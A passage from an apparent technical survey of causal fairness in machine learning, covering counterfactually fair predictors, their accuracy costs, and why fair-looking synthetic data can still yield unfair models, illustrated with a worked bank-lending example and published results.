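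Rosenblatt and Witter's work still provides a useful test. If A has no causes in the model, its whole effect counts as unfair, and the noise is recoverable, then a predictor that violates demographic parity is not counterfactually fair. They also warn that an analyst who can choose the causal model freely can present any predictor with demographic parity as counterfactually fair. Silva argues that once outside knowledge has fixed the model, satisfying demographic parity does not prove counterfactual fairness. The two sides disagree less about the mathematics than their papers' titles suggest. Rosenblatt and Witter cite an earlier proof that demographic parity does not guarantee counterfactual fairness under a given causal model, and reply that in their setting nobody has specified one. But without a specified model there is no fact about what a person's prediction would have been with a different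 value of A, so their second theorem shows that counterfactual fairness is easy to misuse, not that it is the same as demographic parity.

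## Training a fair predictor from a causal model

The simplest way to make a predictor counterfactually fair is to give it only inputs that the protected attribute A does not affect. Kusner and colleagues proved that this always works, because changing A does not change those inputs or any prediction computed from them.

Few columns in real datasets meet this condition. When A affects every other column, as in the bank example, Kusner and colleagues infer the background variables and predict from those.

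### The FairLearning algorithm

Their algorithm, FairLearning, needs a causal model in which the background variables U do not depend on A. It then works as follows:

1. For each person in the training data, draw several plausible values of U, given the person's A and other characteristics. The recorded outcome plays no part in this, because it will not exist yet for a new applicant.
2. Replace the person with several copies, one for each draw, all with the same recorded outcome.
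3. Fit an ordinary predictor g of the outcome, using only U and any columns that A does not affect.
4. For a new person, infer U from their A and other characteristics, and report the average of g over the plausible values.

At the bank, U consists of the two random numbers that determine each applicant's R and B. With enough data, g becomes the average of the officers' scores that someone with those numbers would get with A = 0 and with A = 1. The reported scores are then:

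| R | B | Officers' score, A = 1 | FairLearning, A = 1 | Officers' score, A = 0 | FairLearning, A = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.90 | 0.66 | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.70 | 0.53 | 0.50 | 0.68 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.47 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.34 |

Both groups now average 0.50. Applicants with the same R and B get a higher score if A = 0, because they did as well from a worse starting position. The bank needs to know A to compute these scores, which is awkward under the disparate treatment doctrine.

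The scores are still not exactly counterfactually fair, because the bank only has estimates of the random numbers. If it knew the true ones, the function g would be counterfactually fair. The applicant with A = R = B = 0 scores 0.34. Had A been 1, the bank would usually have seen a different R and B, and the score would have averaged 0.40. This gap of 0.06 is much smaller than the gap in the officers' scores, where the same comparison gives 0.10 and 0.58.

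### Three levels of causal assumption

Kusner and colleagues describe three levels of assumption. Level 1 uses only recorded columns that A does not affect. It requires knowing only which variables A affects, but at the bank it would give everyone a score of 0.50.

Level 2 adds hidden variables, such as a student's knowledge, that influence the recorded columns with some randomness. An analyst chooses these hidden variables using knowledge of the field and can infer their values only approximately.

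Level 3 assumes that each column is an exact function of its causes and an error term, so the predictor can recover the error and use it. This level extracts the most information from the data.

The stronger assumptions are hard to check. Kusner and colleagues acknowledge that even experiments on every variable would not determine which equations are right, and they advise treating equations that pass the available tests as provisional conjectures.

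### How dropping the protected attribute can create unfairness

In the red car example, the preference for red cars is X = αA + βU and the accident rate is γU, where U is aggressiveness. Suppose an insurer leaves out A and regresses accidents on X alone. The coefficient of X is

λ = βγ Var(U) / (α² Var(A) + β² Var(U))

If α = 2, β = γ = 1, U has a variance of 1, and the two groups are of equal size (so A has a variance of 0.25), then λ = 0.5. Two equally aggressive drivers from different groups differ by 2 in X, so their predicted accident rates differ by 1, which is the true effect of one standard deviation of aggressiveness. These two drivers actually have the same accident rate, so the insurer has created a disparity that does not exist in the outcome. Including A in the regression would remove it.

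Including A works here only because A has no effect on accidents. Kusner and colleagues contrast this with predicting arrests. Living in a heavily policed neighbourhood (X) itself leads to more arrests, so Y = γU + θX. Race affects X and therefore Y. A regression on X and A reproduces Y, including the part that comes from race, θαA. The same happens if a university predicts graduates' success from their academic records and sex, and employers discriminate by sex. An analyst therefore cannot tell from the list of inputs whether a regression is fair.

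### The law school experiment

Kusner and colleagues tested their approach on a survey of 21,790 students at 163 US law schools. The task was to predict first-year grades from entrance exam scores (LSAT) and earlier grades (GPA), with race and sex as protected attributes. They trained on 80% of the students and tested on the rest.

"Counterfactual Fairness" assumes that race and sex affect all the recorded scores, which rules out Level 1. The Level 2 model, Fair K, assumes that a hidden variable, knowledge, affects GPA, LSAT score and first-year grades but does not depend on race or sex. It predicts first-year grades from inferred knowledge. The Level 3 model, Fair Add, first predicts GPA and LSAT score from race and sex, then uses the errors of those two predictions to predict first-year grades.

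| Model | Inputs | Root mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Full | GPA, LSAT, race, sex | 0.873 |
| Unaware | GPA, LSAT | 0.894 |
| Fair K | Inferred knowledge | 0.929 |
| Fair Add | Errors of GPA and LSAT | 0.918 |

Fair K's error is about 6% higher than the full model's, and Fair Add's about 5% higher.

To check fairness, Kusner and colleagues assumed that the Level 2 model was true, used it to generate students with their actual and counterfactual race and sex, and compared the predicted grades. The full model's predictions shifted when race changed but hardly at all when sex changed, because the fitted causal model had only a weak link from sex to GPA and LSAT. The unaware model's predictions shifted in a similar pattern, but less.

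The check covered only these two models. Fair K would have been certain to pass, because the check assumes the same causal model that Fair K relies on. Kusner and colleagues reply that researchers normally test causal methods on data that obey the methods' assumptions, and that validating the causal model is a separate task. This is reasonable for a first test of an algorithm, but it means that the experiment estimates how much predictive accuracy is lost to fairness if the model of knowledge is right, and provides no evidence that the model is right.

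### Bounding the unfair effect during training

Path-specific methods try to keep the legitimate part of the effect of A. Nabi and Shpitser do this with a constraint. Maximum likelihood estimation normally chooses the parameters that make the recorded data most probable. They solve instead

maximise likelihood(data; parameters), subject to ε₁ ≤ estimated unfair effect ≤ ε₂

where the user sets the two bounds. In a linear regression where only the direct route is unfair, the unfair effect is the coefficient of A, so setting both bounds to zero amounts to dropping A. Longer routes involve the coefficients of several equations at once.

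The fitted model describes a hypothetical fair world that is as close as possible to the real one. But new applicants come from the real world, where the unfair routes have already affected their characteristics. Nabi and Shpitser therefore average over every variable whose equation the constraint may have changed. Their simplest estimator predicts from only A and baseline characteristics such as age, and some others use the baseline characteristics alone. The bank's file has no baseline characteristics, so the simplest estimator would give everyone in a group the same score, whatever their qualification.

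On COMPAS, Nabi and Shpitser treated the direct effect of race as unfair and its effect through prior convictions as legitimate. In the unconstrained model, the direct effect of changing a defendant's race from White to Black was to multiply the odds of reoffending by 1.3. Constraining this ratio to between 0.95 and 1.05 lowered accuracy from 67.8% to 66.4%, while dropping race lowered it to 64.0%. On Adult, they treated both the direct effect of sex and its effect through marital status as unfair. Accuracy fell from 82% to 72%, which is lower than predicting a low income for everybody would achieve.

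The constraint also depends on a correct estimate of the unfair effect. In a simulation where the true effect was about 3, Nabi and Shpitser deliberately used a wrong model of the outcome. The constrained effect was between −0.5 and 0.5 when estimated with that model, but still 3.07 when estimated with a more robust method. They recommend estimators that do not rely on the outcome model.

### Correcting a person's characteristics

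Chiappa and Gillam argue that averaging throws away too much information about the individual. Their method leaves the model unconstrained and corrects the characteristics that A has affected along unfair routes.

Suppose the direct and postcode routes are unfair at the bank, and A = 1 is the baseline. For the applicant with A = R = B = 0, the method infers the random number behind the postcode, works out what the postcode would have been with A = 1, and leaves the qualification unchanged. The corrected score is 0.45, compared with 0.10 from the officers. Corrected scores average 0.62 across the group A = 0. The group A = 1 needs no correction and averages 0.70, so the remaining gap of 0.08 is due to qualification.

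At prediction time this requires the person's protected attribute, their other characteristics and the trained model that infers the hidden variables. Chiappa and Gillam use neural networks for the inference, so the relationships need not be linear. But if the model fits badly, the hidden variables can contain some of the unfair effect, which then remains in the corrected prediction. To reduce this, Chiappa and Gillam add a penalty during training that makes the distribution of the hidden variables similar in both groups.

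The penalty also reduces accuracy. On the Adult dataset, with the same unfair routes as Nabi and Shpitser, Chiappa and Gillam trained for 5,000 steps without the penalty and then switched it on. By step 15,000, the dependence between sex and the hidden variable for marital status had fallen about 200-fold, and the accuracy of the fair predictions had dropped from 81.7% to 79.4%. By step 20,000, accuracy was down to 74.0%, which they describe as the level of a dummy classifier. Much of the advantage over averaging therefore depends on when training stops.

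The correction did better in simpler settings. Chiappa and Gillam altered the Berkeley data to add direct discrimination against women. Accuracy was 71.6% with the direct link, 67.9% when predicting from department alone, and 67.1% with their method. On the German Credit dataset of 1,000 loan applicants, accuracy was 76.0% with or without the correction, although the test set had only 300 people.

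### The accuracy cost of counterfactual fairness

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Fairness by Combining Factual and Counterfactual Predictions*, work out how much accuracy any counterfactually fair predictor must lose. They assume that U is independent of A, and that a person's A and other characteristics determine U exactly, so each person has only one counterfactual. The best fair predictor then takes the most accurate unfair predictor and averages two of its scores:

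fair score = P(A = a) × score with actual characteristics + P(A = a′) × score with counterfactual characteristics

A person and their counterfactual get the same average, which makes it fair. For squared error, the unavoidable cost is

Var(A) × average over U of (E[Y | U, A = 1] − E[Y | U, A = 0])²

The reduction in accuracy is therefore large when A has a large effect on the outcomes of people with the same background variables. For classifiers that predict probabilities, with accuracy measured by the usual logarithmic loss, the reduction equals the conditional mutual information between A and Y given U, which measures how much knowing A still helps to predict the outcome once U is known.

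If the bank could record the two random numbers, its best unfair predictor would have a mean squared error of 0.165, and its best counterfactually fair predictor would have an error of 0.214. Giving everyone a score of 0.50 has an error of 0.25, so requiring fairness would eliminate more than half of the achievable improvement over that constant score.

When Y is the officers' decision, this loss of accuracy comes entirely from not reproducing the effects of A on that decision, including the officers' prejudice. When Y is repayment, the predictor is less accurate about who will repay.

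Zhou and colleagues' method of averaging scores works with any trained predictor and would be exactly fair if the counterfactuals were known. If each estimated counterfactual is within ε of the true one, and the predictor's score changes by at most L per unit of distance, the remaining unfairness is at most Lε. In simulations with known counterfactuals, averaging the scores gave lower errors than predicting from U alone or averaging the characteristics before predicting.

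When the counterfactuals are estimated, they recommend training the predictor on them as well, pairing each one with the person's original outcome. They tested this on artificial law school data, using counterfactuals from a generative model they had trained on the real survey. Their method had the lowest error of those they compared at a given level of unfairness.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

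*Counterfactually Fair Regression via Optimal Transport* (Generali Lince, Gaucher and colleagues, 2026) gives the strongest statistical guarantees among recent methods. In the counterfactual, the method holds a hidden quantity V, such as a student's ability, fixed and redraws all other noise. Counterfactual fairness then becomes demographic parity among people with the same V, which is in effect conditional fairness with an inferred quantity as the explanatory variable.

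If, for example, a woman's original prediction is at the 70th percentile among women of her ability, the best fair predictor gives her the average of the 70th-percentile predictions for women and for men of that ability, weighted by group size. This method adjusts the output of an existing model and needs no new outcome data.

Generali Lince and colleagues prove that with data on n people, their bounds on the unfairness and on the error added by estimation shrink roughly as n^(−1/3), so reducing the bounds to a tenth takes about 1,000 times as much data. They also prove that, in general, no method can estimate the best fair predictor at a faster rate.

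They compared three methods on Black and White students in the law school data, and estimated ability either with a structural model like Kusner and colleagues' or with a neural network. All the figures are relative to an uncorrected model, which scores 1:

| Ability estimated with | Method | Prediction error | Counterfactual unfairness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structural model | Fair K | 1.086 | 0.0015 |
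| Structural model | Demographic parity method | 1.052 | 0.088 |
| Structural model | Generali Lince and colleagues | 1.054 | 0.0091 |
| Neural network | Fair K | 1.003 | 0.40 |
| Neural network | Demographic parity method | 1.024 | 16.6 |
| Neural network | Generali Lince and colleagues | 1.002 | 0.20 |

The new method removes 99% of the measured unfairness with the structural model, adding about 5% to the error, but only 80% with the neural network. The measure of unfairness uses the same estimates of ability as the method, so neither figure would show whether those estimates are wrong.

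An institution can also accept some unfairness. Generali Lince and colleagues show that the best compromise is a weighted average of the unfair and fair predictions. Weighting the two equally leaves a quarter of the original unfairness and loses a quarter as much accuracy as using only the fair predictions.

Wasif, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Individual Fairness Without Centralized Data*, consider a bank, an employer and a credit bureau that each hold different columns about the same people. Their method needs no causal graph. It uses a declared policy to sort the columns into those A does not affect, permitted mediators and forbidden proxies, and training penalises predictions that change when A changes. On three datasets from credit, healthcare and criminal justice, up to 98% fewer decisions flipped than with strong baselines. Wasif and colleagues caution that their automatic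 screening of columns does not identify causes. They aim to make decisions stable and do not claim to remove every effect through the mediators.

*Tuning Derivatives for Causal Fairness in Machine Learning* (2026) retrains an unconstrained neural network with a penalty based on allowed and forbidden paths. When no fully fair predictor exists, the user can trade one measure of unfairness against another. *Counterfactually Fair Conformal Prediction* (2025) extends counterfactual fairness from single predictions to prediction sets, which are ranges or lists of likely outcomes.

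### Whether causally fair decisions leave everyone worse off

Fair predictions matter because people use them to make decisions. In *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences*, Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues (2022) prove that decision policies that satisfy counterfactual fairness or path-specific fairness are almost always strongly Pareto dominated, meaning that there is another policy within the same budget that every stakeholder would prefer. They prove the same for causal versions of equalised odds, which compare people by what would happen if they were admitted.

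Their example is a college with a limited number of places. A stakeholder values an applicant at

probability of graduating if admitted + λ × (1 if the applicant is from the target group, otherwise 0)

where λ is zero or more and differs between stakeholders. The theorem assumes that stakeholders agree on which applicants are worth admitting at all and on how to rank applicants within each group. They can disagree about how much diversity is worth. The theorem also excludes cases where many applicants have exactly the same value. "Almost always" has a technical meaning here. Exceptions exist, but a distribution of applicants drawn at random would have zero probability of being one.

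Under these assumptions, every undominated policy admits everyone above a cut-off, which can differ between groups. A causal fairness constraint almost always rules these policies out.

Nilforoshan and colleagues simulated 100,000 applicants to a college. In the simulation, race affects educational opportunities, which affect preparation and test scores, and the college sees only race and the test score. For every causal definition of fairness they tested, another policy produced more graduates and more students from the target group than the policy chosen under that definition. Counterfactual fairness had the most extreme result, because it forced the college to admit everyone with the same probability. If the college also knew applicants' ages, and race had no effect on age, it could select by age but still not by test score.

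The bank has the same problem. An applicant with A = R = B = 0 might have had any combination of R and B if A had been 1, and so might an applicant with A = R = B = 1 if A had been 0. Counterfactual fairness requires each applicant's approval probability to equal the average over their possible counterfactuals. If one type of applicant has the highest probability, the average can only match it if all of that type's possible counterfactuals have the same probability. These links connect all eight types, so the only exactly fair rule based on A, R and B is a lottery that gives every applicant the same chance. The FairLearning scores therefore could not be exactly fair.

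Suppose the bank can approve half of its applicants. A lottery approves 50% of each group, and half of the successful applicants are qualified. The bank could instead approve 52% of the group A = 0, including all of its qualified members, and 48% of the group A = 1, choosing only qualified applicants. Then 88% of the successful applicants are qualified, and more of them come from the disadvantaged group. Anyone who values either of these outcomes and does not object to the other prefers the second policy.

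One reply is that the lottery depends on counterfactuals being uncertain. Nilforoshan and colleagues acknowledge that if race shifted every applicant's test score by the same amount, the college could use cut-offs that differ by that amount and still be counterfactually fair. Fair Add makes an assumption of this kind. With a single test score, the main theorem does not apply to such a model, because it requires applicants' actual and counterfactual values to vary at least partly independently. Nilforoshan and colleagues consider a constant shift unrealistic, since race probably affects different people's scores in different ways. Defenders of exact counterfactual fairness therefore have to either make a strong assumption about individuals or accept a severe restriction on decisions.

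The theorem also counts only preferences about who is admitted and who graduates. Someone who believes that race should not influence a decision, whatever the results, could reasonably accept a dominated policy. The admissions model leaves out long-term effects too. For example, in an appendix written five years earlier, Kusner and colleagues argue that fair lending could lead to more successful businesses owned by women and so gradually reduce customers' prejudice.

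Nilforoshan and colleagues would rather choose policies directly by their expected consequences and state any preference for diversity in the objective. This still requires causal reasoning, because the college has to estimate how admission changes an applicant's chance of graduating. The college also has to find out how much its stakeholders value diversity, which the researchers acknowledge is difficult in practice.

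## What it means for synthetic data to be fair

A method for training fair predictors helps only if the person who trains the predictor chooses to use it. An institution that publishes data has little influence over that choice. Abroshan, Elliott and Khalili (2024) point out in *Imposing Fairness Constraints in Synthetic Data Generation* that no training data can stop a user from building an unfair predictor, such as one that accepts only men. They aim instead to align users' incentives, so that a user who cares only about accuracy still ends up with a fair model.

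Equal outcomes across groups in a synthetic table do not make a model trained on that table fair, because users will apply the model to real people, whose characteristics still depend on the protected attribute.

### Two repairs that fail at the bank

Suppose the bank generates a table from its causal model and cuts every arrow out of A. Wherever the equation for R, B or Y needs the applicant's A, the bank supplies a random surrogate value, drawn separately for each equation. Half of the invented applicants in each group are then qualified, and half have the favoured postcode. The chance of approval, averaged over the surrogate, is

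0.1 + 0.4R + 0.2B + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.2 + 0.4R + 0.2B

Both groups in the table have an approval rate of 0.50, so the parity gap is 0. But a model trained on the table learns the score 0.2 + 0.4R + 0.2B, and real applicants get these averages:

- A = 1: 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.60
- A = 0: 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.40

The gap is 0.20. Removing the arrow from A to postcode changed only the synthetic applicants' postcodes. Real applicants' postcodes still depend on A, and living in the favoured postcode still improves an applicant's prediction.

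The bank might instead delete the column A from its original file. Nobody can then compute a gap within the table, because the table no longer shows who belongs to which group. A model trained on it learns the average approval rate for each combination of R and B:

| R | B | Share with A = 1 | Learned score, column A deleted | Learned score, arrows out of A cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.80 |
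| 1 | 0 | 0.27 | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.73 | 0.45 | 0.40 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.20 |

After deletion, the average scores are about 0.64 and 0.36, a gap of about 0.275. This is worse than cutting the arrows because postcode and qualification now act as proxies for A. The favoured postcode adds 0.32 to the score, although it added only 0.20 to the officers' approval probability. Van Breugel and colleagues explain this as confounding, because the hidden A is an unrecorded common cause of postcode and approval, which strengthens the association between them.

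The result of cutting the arrows also depends on how the bank draws the surrogates. If it gave all three equations the same random value, R, B and Y would keep their original relationships to one another. The table would amount to the original file with a meaningless column A, and the gap on real applicants would be 0.275 again.

The gap can grow further when the bank turns scores into decisions. If the bank can afford to lend to only 28% of applicants, either model leads it to approve exactly those with R = 1 and B = 1. It then approves 48% of the group A = 1 and 8% of the group A = 0, a gap of 0.40, which is as large as the gap in the officers' own decisions.

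Deletion had mixed results in van Breugel and colleagues' experiments. They added discrimination against one ethnic group to a credit dataset, and deleting ethnicity before generating the synthetic data lowered the gap from 0.52 to 0.41 with one standard generator. With the same type of generator on the Adult dataset, deleting sex lowered the gap from 0.19 to 0.08.

### The definition of distributional fairness

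Van Breugel and colleagues' definition is about the model that the data produce. Write P′ for the distribution of the synthetic data and P for the evaluation distribution, the population on which people will use the model. The synthetic data are fair, relative to a chosen fairness notion and to P, if the best predictor of Y trained on P′ satisfies that notion on P. When Y is 0 or 1, the best predictor is the probability

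f*(x) = P′(Y = 1 | x)

where x stands for all the other columns. To check a table, one works out f* from the synthetic data, applies it to people from P, and tests the notion there.

The table with every arrow out of A cut has f* = 0.2 + 0.4R + 0.2B. It satisfies fairness through unawareness because f* does not use A. It fails demographic parity, with a gap of 0.20. It also fails conditional fairness with qualification as the explanatory variable, because the scores of equally qualified applicants from the two groups differ by 0.12 on average. Calling a table fair therefore means little without naming the fairness notion and the population.

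The definition refers to the best predictor because van Breugel and colleagues consider a publisher who does not trust users to care about anything but performance. If the best predictor is fair, such users have no reason to build an unfair one. This works only if users can come close to the best predictor, which van Breugel and colleagues say is possible with enough synthetic data and a sufficiently flexible model, such as a neural network.

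Either condition can fail. Suppose the bank publishes a table where the approval chance is 0.3 + 0.4R, while qualification (R) and postcode (B) depend on group (A) as they do in reality. The best predictor uses only R, so the table is fair under conditional fairness. But a user who discards the qualification column and predicts from postcode would learn a score of 0.52 for the favoured area and 0.48 for the other, because more people in the favoured area are qualified. The average scores of equally qualified applicants from the two groups would differ by about 0.03.

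A user with only 400 rows could get a similar gap by chance, even with the right columns. In a table that small, approval rates for equally qualified applicants could easily differ by 0.05 between the two areas, and a flexible model might learn the difference. The bank can prevent this by generating more rows, but it cannot control which columns people use.

### Choosing the evaluation distribution

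Van Breugel and colleagues note that if the evaluation distribution were the synthetic data itself, any dataset could meet the definition once its publisher deleted or randomised A. They therefore use the original, biased population unless they state otherwise, because they expect people to deploy the models there.

This choice matters for every fairness notion that depends on how characteristics are distributed, but not for fairness through unawareness, which concerns only the predictor's inputs. In a town where both groups were equally likely to have the favoured postcode, the score 0.2 + 0.4R + 0.2B would have a gap of only 0.08. If 90% of one group and 10% of the other had it, the gap would be 0.24. A publisher that promises demographic parity therefore makes a claim about a particular population, and its users may work with a different one.

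Users without access to the real records cannot check the claim either. If they test on held-out synthetic rows, they will measure a gap of 0 in the bank's example. So the publisher has to run the test on real people's records before releasing the data.

That test needs a reasonably large sample. A bound in *Achieving Non-Discrimination in Prediction* (Zhang, Wu and Wu, 2017) implies that with 5,000 people in each group, the measured gap in recorded decisions is within 0.05 of the true gap with a probability above 99%. The same reasoning applies to a predictor that the publisher fixes before the test.

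*FairDiffuseVQVAE* (2026) introduces a generator for tabular data and warns that a model trained on debiased data may appear fair while operating in a biased world. It adds that even a test on the original population measures the classifier, not the decisions people later make with it.

### Alternative definitions

Abroshan and colleagues constrain the outcomes in the synthetic table. They look for the distribution closest to the real data among those whose outcomes satisfy the chosen notion of fairness. Demographic parity requires equal rates of favourable outcomes in the two groups. The table with every arrow out of A cut meets this constraint, so the constraint alone does not guarantee a fair model.

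The rest of their argument relies on an accurate predictor and on the two distributions being close. If the outcome gap in the table is δ and a classifier makes errors on at most a share ε of it, they prove that the classifier's gap on the synthetic data is at most

ε × (1/P′(A = 0) + 1/P′(A = 1)) + δ

For real people, the bound grows with the distance between P and P′. When the two groups are of equal size, it is 4ε + δ. Even the best classifier misclassifies 30% of the bank's table with the cut arrows, which gives a bound of 1.2. This is useless because no gap can exceed 1. With δ = 0, guaranteeing a gap below 0.10 would require an error rate below 2.5%. Abroshan and colleagues acknowledge that such accuracy may be impossible, and suggest looking for similar results about the best achievable predictor.

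Their experiment on Adult shows another difficulty. They trained a generator with a penalty for outcomes predictable from sex, then trained logistic regressions on its data. The gap was 0.187 for a model trained on the original data, 0.098 with a light penalty and 0.025 with a penalty nine times as heavy. But the direct effect of sex on the predictions, with all other columns fixed, rose from 0.021 to 0.217. The model probably used sex to offset differences in the other columns.

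The same pattern occurs in the earlier bank example where the routes cancel exactly and the approval chance is 0.3 + 0.4R + 0.2B − 0.2A. A model that uses A gives both groups the same average score, but if a lender dropped A to avoid disparate treatment, the groups' average scores would differ by about 0.125.

Both definitions concern a single outcome. If the bank repaired only the approval column, a firm could still use the table to predict postcode from A, with a gap of 0.60. FLIP, the method in *Achieving Hilbert-Schmidt Independence Under Rényi Differential Privacy* (2025), removes the protected attribute's influence without assuming what users will predict. But cutting every arrow out of A also removes its influence from every column of the bank's table, and the resulting model was still unfair to real applicants. Methods with this aim therefore need testing on real people too.

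*Disparate Impact in Synthetic Data Generation* (Andrey, Le Bars et al., 2026) uses "fair" in a different sense. It assumes that the real data are sound and evaluates whether the synthetic version is equally useful for every group. For example, if replacing real training data with synthetic data lowers a classifier's accuracy by 2 percentage points for one group and by 10 for another, the disparity is 8 points.

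Such disparities can arise because one group is smaller, because its columns are related in more complicated ways, or because the noise added for differential privacy affects it more. A perfect copy of the bank's file would be fair in this sense, even though it would reproduce the whole gap of 0.40. A publisher could reasonably care about both kinds of fairness, but a good result on one is not evidence of a good result on the other.

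### Tests on synthetic and real people

Researchers who repair training data have often assumed that a model trained on data without discrimination will not discriminate. Zhang and colleagues identified two problems with this assumption, one of which is that classifiers make errors. A group's predicted approval rate equals its recorded rate, plus the share wrongly approved, minus the share wrongly refused, so groups with equal recorded rates can still have different predicted rates. In the bank's table with the term −0.2A, for example, a classifier that approves everyone with a score above 0.5 approves 48% of the group A = 1 and 40% of the group A = 0.

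The other problem affects methods that alter people's characteristics as well as their outcomes. New applicants have unaltered characteristics, so the guarantee no longer holds. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a method with a guarantee should change only the outcome column.

*FairGAN* (Xu, Yuan and colleagues, 2018) directly compares tests on synthetic and real people. FairGAN is a generative adversarial network, in which a generator learns to produce rows that another network, the discriminator, cannot distinguish from real ones. It adds a second discriminator that is trained to predict a person's sex from the rest of the generated row, and trains the generator to make that prediction fail.

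As a simple alternative, Xu and colleagues generated all the other columns of Adult realistically and assigned sex at random, which is equivalent to deleting it. They made five datasets with each method and trained classifiers that did not use sex. For a linear classifier, the average gaps were:

| Training data | Outcome gap in the data | Classifier's gap on synthetic people | Classifier's gap on real people |
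|---|---|---|---|
| Original Adult data | 0.199 | – | 0.178 |
| Ordinary generator | 0.180 | 0.134 | 0.171 |
| Sex assigned at random | 0.003 | 0.002 | 0.158 |
| FairGAN | 0.041 | 0.037 | 0.046 |

Random assignment looks much better than FairGAN when judged by the data alone. But on real people, its gap is more than three times as large as FairGAN's and barely smaller than the gap with no repair. This makes sense, because randomising a column cannot affect a classifier that doesn't use it.

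Xu and colleagues argue that FairGAN works because a classifier will treat real men and women equally if it is trained on generated columns that are independent of sex. The bank's table with the cut arrows is a counterexample, since A is independent of every other column but the gap on real applicants is still 0.20. FairGAN's result on Adult is therefore an empirical finding about that one dataset, and the result is fairly unstable. The standard deviation across the five datasets was 0.042, almost as large as the average gap, and van Breugel and colleagues later measured a gap of 0.097 for FairGAN on Adult.

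Rajabi and Garibay (2021), in *TabFairGAN*, used a simpler method. They first trained a generator to imitate the real data, then continued training with a penalty proportional to the difference between the groups' rates of favourable outcomes. They tested it on four datasets by training a decision tree on the synthetic data:

| Dataset | Protected attribute | Outcome gap in the original data | Outcome gap in the synthetic data | Decision tree's gap |
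|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | Sex | 0.195 | 0.009 | 0.082 |
| Portuguese bank marketing | Age | 0.126 | 0.001 | 0.060 |
| COMPAS | Race | 0.258 | 0.009 | 0.208 |
| Law school | Race | 0.302 | 0.024 | 0.153 |

The penalty almost eliminated the gap in the data every time, but models trained on the data still had substantial gaps. The results were worst on COMPAS, where the outcome was the tool's own risk score. That score had a correlation of 0.757 with a column for the recommended supervision level. Rajabi and Garibay conclude that such proxies still carried the disparity, which a penalty on the outcome alone does not address.

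*Fair Synthetic Data Does Not Necessarily Lead to Fair Models* (Eitan, Cavaglione and colleagues, 2022) reproduced some of these results and varied the strength of the penalty. Across most of the range, the synthetic data had a low gap, but models trained on it had a high gap on real data. A very weak penalty left the synthetic data unfair too, and a very strong one made the generator give nearly everyone the most common outcome, which leaves nothing for a model to learn.

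More recent work finds both problems with other generators. Golob and colleagues measured every gap on real people in 2,520 runs. Some of their generators reproduce noisy counts for selected pairs of columns. For demographic parity, the team prevented these generators from selecting any pair that would complete a path between the protected attribute and the outcome. Classifiers trained on the resulting data still had an average gap of 0.103 on Adult, down from 0.210, and 0.168 on COMPAS, down from 0.234. One likely reason is that the rule can break a path at either end. If it separates sex from marital status but leaves marital status connected to income, a classifier can still use marital status, just as the bank's model used postcode.

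Golob and colleagues also cut edges in causal generators built on diffusion models, which create data by gradually removing noise. On the Adult dataset, this lowered the average gap from 0.159 to 0.025, but the classifiers' AUC fell from 0.805 to 0.493, so they were no better than guessing.

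## Which causal edges must be removed for each fairness notion

Cutting every arrow out of A in the bank's first repaired table still left a gap of 0.20 on real applicants. Two of the three cuts were in the wrong place because they changed the qualifications and postcodes of synthetic applicants, which a publisher cannot do for real ones. The cuts that matter are the ones around the outcome, because they affect which columns a model learns to use.

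### The graphical condition

The synthetic graph describes the published table, and the publisher can edit it. The evaluation graph describes the real people on whom others will use the model, and it stays as it is. Van Breugel and colleagues link the two graphs in one condition for conditional fairness. Take every column V in the Markov boundary of Y in the synthetic graph. In the evaluation graph, the explanatory variables must d-separate each of these columns from A:

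A ⊥ V | R for every V in the boundary of Y

Here R is the set of all explanatory variables, which in the bank example contains only qualification. A column in R counts as separated because it cannot vary once it is held fixed.

The proof has four steps:

1. The best predictor trained on the table is f*(x) = P′(Y = 1 | x). The Markov boundary makes all other columns useless for predicting Y, so f* depends on the boundary columns alone.
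2. By the condition, no open path leads from A to any single boundary column in the evaluation graph. A path from A to the whole set would have to end at one of its members, so no open path leads to the set either.
3. Separation in a graph guarantees independence in the data. Among real people with the same explanatory variables, the boundary columns taken together are therefore independent of A.
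4. A prediction computed from those columns is then independent of A as well, which is conditional fairness.

The second step holds for separation in a graph but would fail for independence in the data. Suppose A and a second column are independent tosses of a fair coin, and a third column is 1 when the two tosses differ and 0 otherwise. Neither the second column nor the third is associated with A on its own, but together they determine A. A publisher who checked each column separately for correlation with A would pass both. The third column fails the graphical condition, because the graph has an arrow to it from A.

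The condition is always sufficient. Van Breugel and colleagues add that it is also necessary if both distributions are faithful to their graphs, so a publisher who leaves in an edge that must be removed gets an unfair table. Without faithfulness, a table can be fair because effects along different paths cancel out. In the earlier example, where the approval chance is 0.3 + 0.4R + 0.2B − 0.2A, every boundary column is connected to A, yet both groups of real applicants have an average approval chance of 0.50.

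Strictly, one must also rule out cancellation in the learned score. Suppose that in the table used for training, A affects qualification but not postcode, and the approval chance is 0.5 + 0.3R − 0.1B. The groups' approval rates in this table differ by 0.06, so nothing cancels there. But suppose real applicants' postcodes depend on A, and this effect offsets the one through qualification, so that the score averages 0.60 in both groups. Such a coincidence is unlikely in practice.

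### Cuts for fairness through unawareness

The three notions that DECAF targets differ only in which columns count as explanatory. For fairness through unawareness, every column except A is explanatory. These columns all count as separated, so only A itself must be removed from the boundary.

A can be in the boundary as a parent of Y, as a child of Y, or as another parent of one of Y's children. The publisher therefore removes any edge between A and Y. For each child C that A and Y share, the publisher also removes either A → C or Y → C.

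Shared children of A and Y are easy to overlook. Suppose the bank's file also records whether each applicant later applied to another bank (C), which happens with probability 0.5 − 0.4Y + 0.3A, and the publisher cuts only A → Y. Among qualified applicants with the unfavoured postcode who applied elsewhere, the chance of having been approved is 0.23 if A = 0 and 0.43 if A = 1. The best predictor still uses A, because C is a collider between A and Y. Cutting either arrow into C removes this dependence. Cutting A → C is usually better for accuracy, since C then still helps to predict Y.

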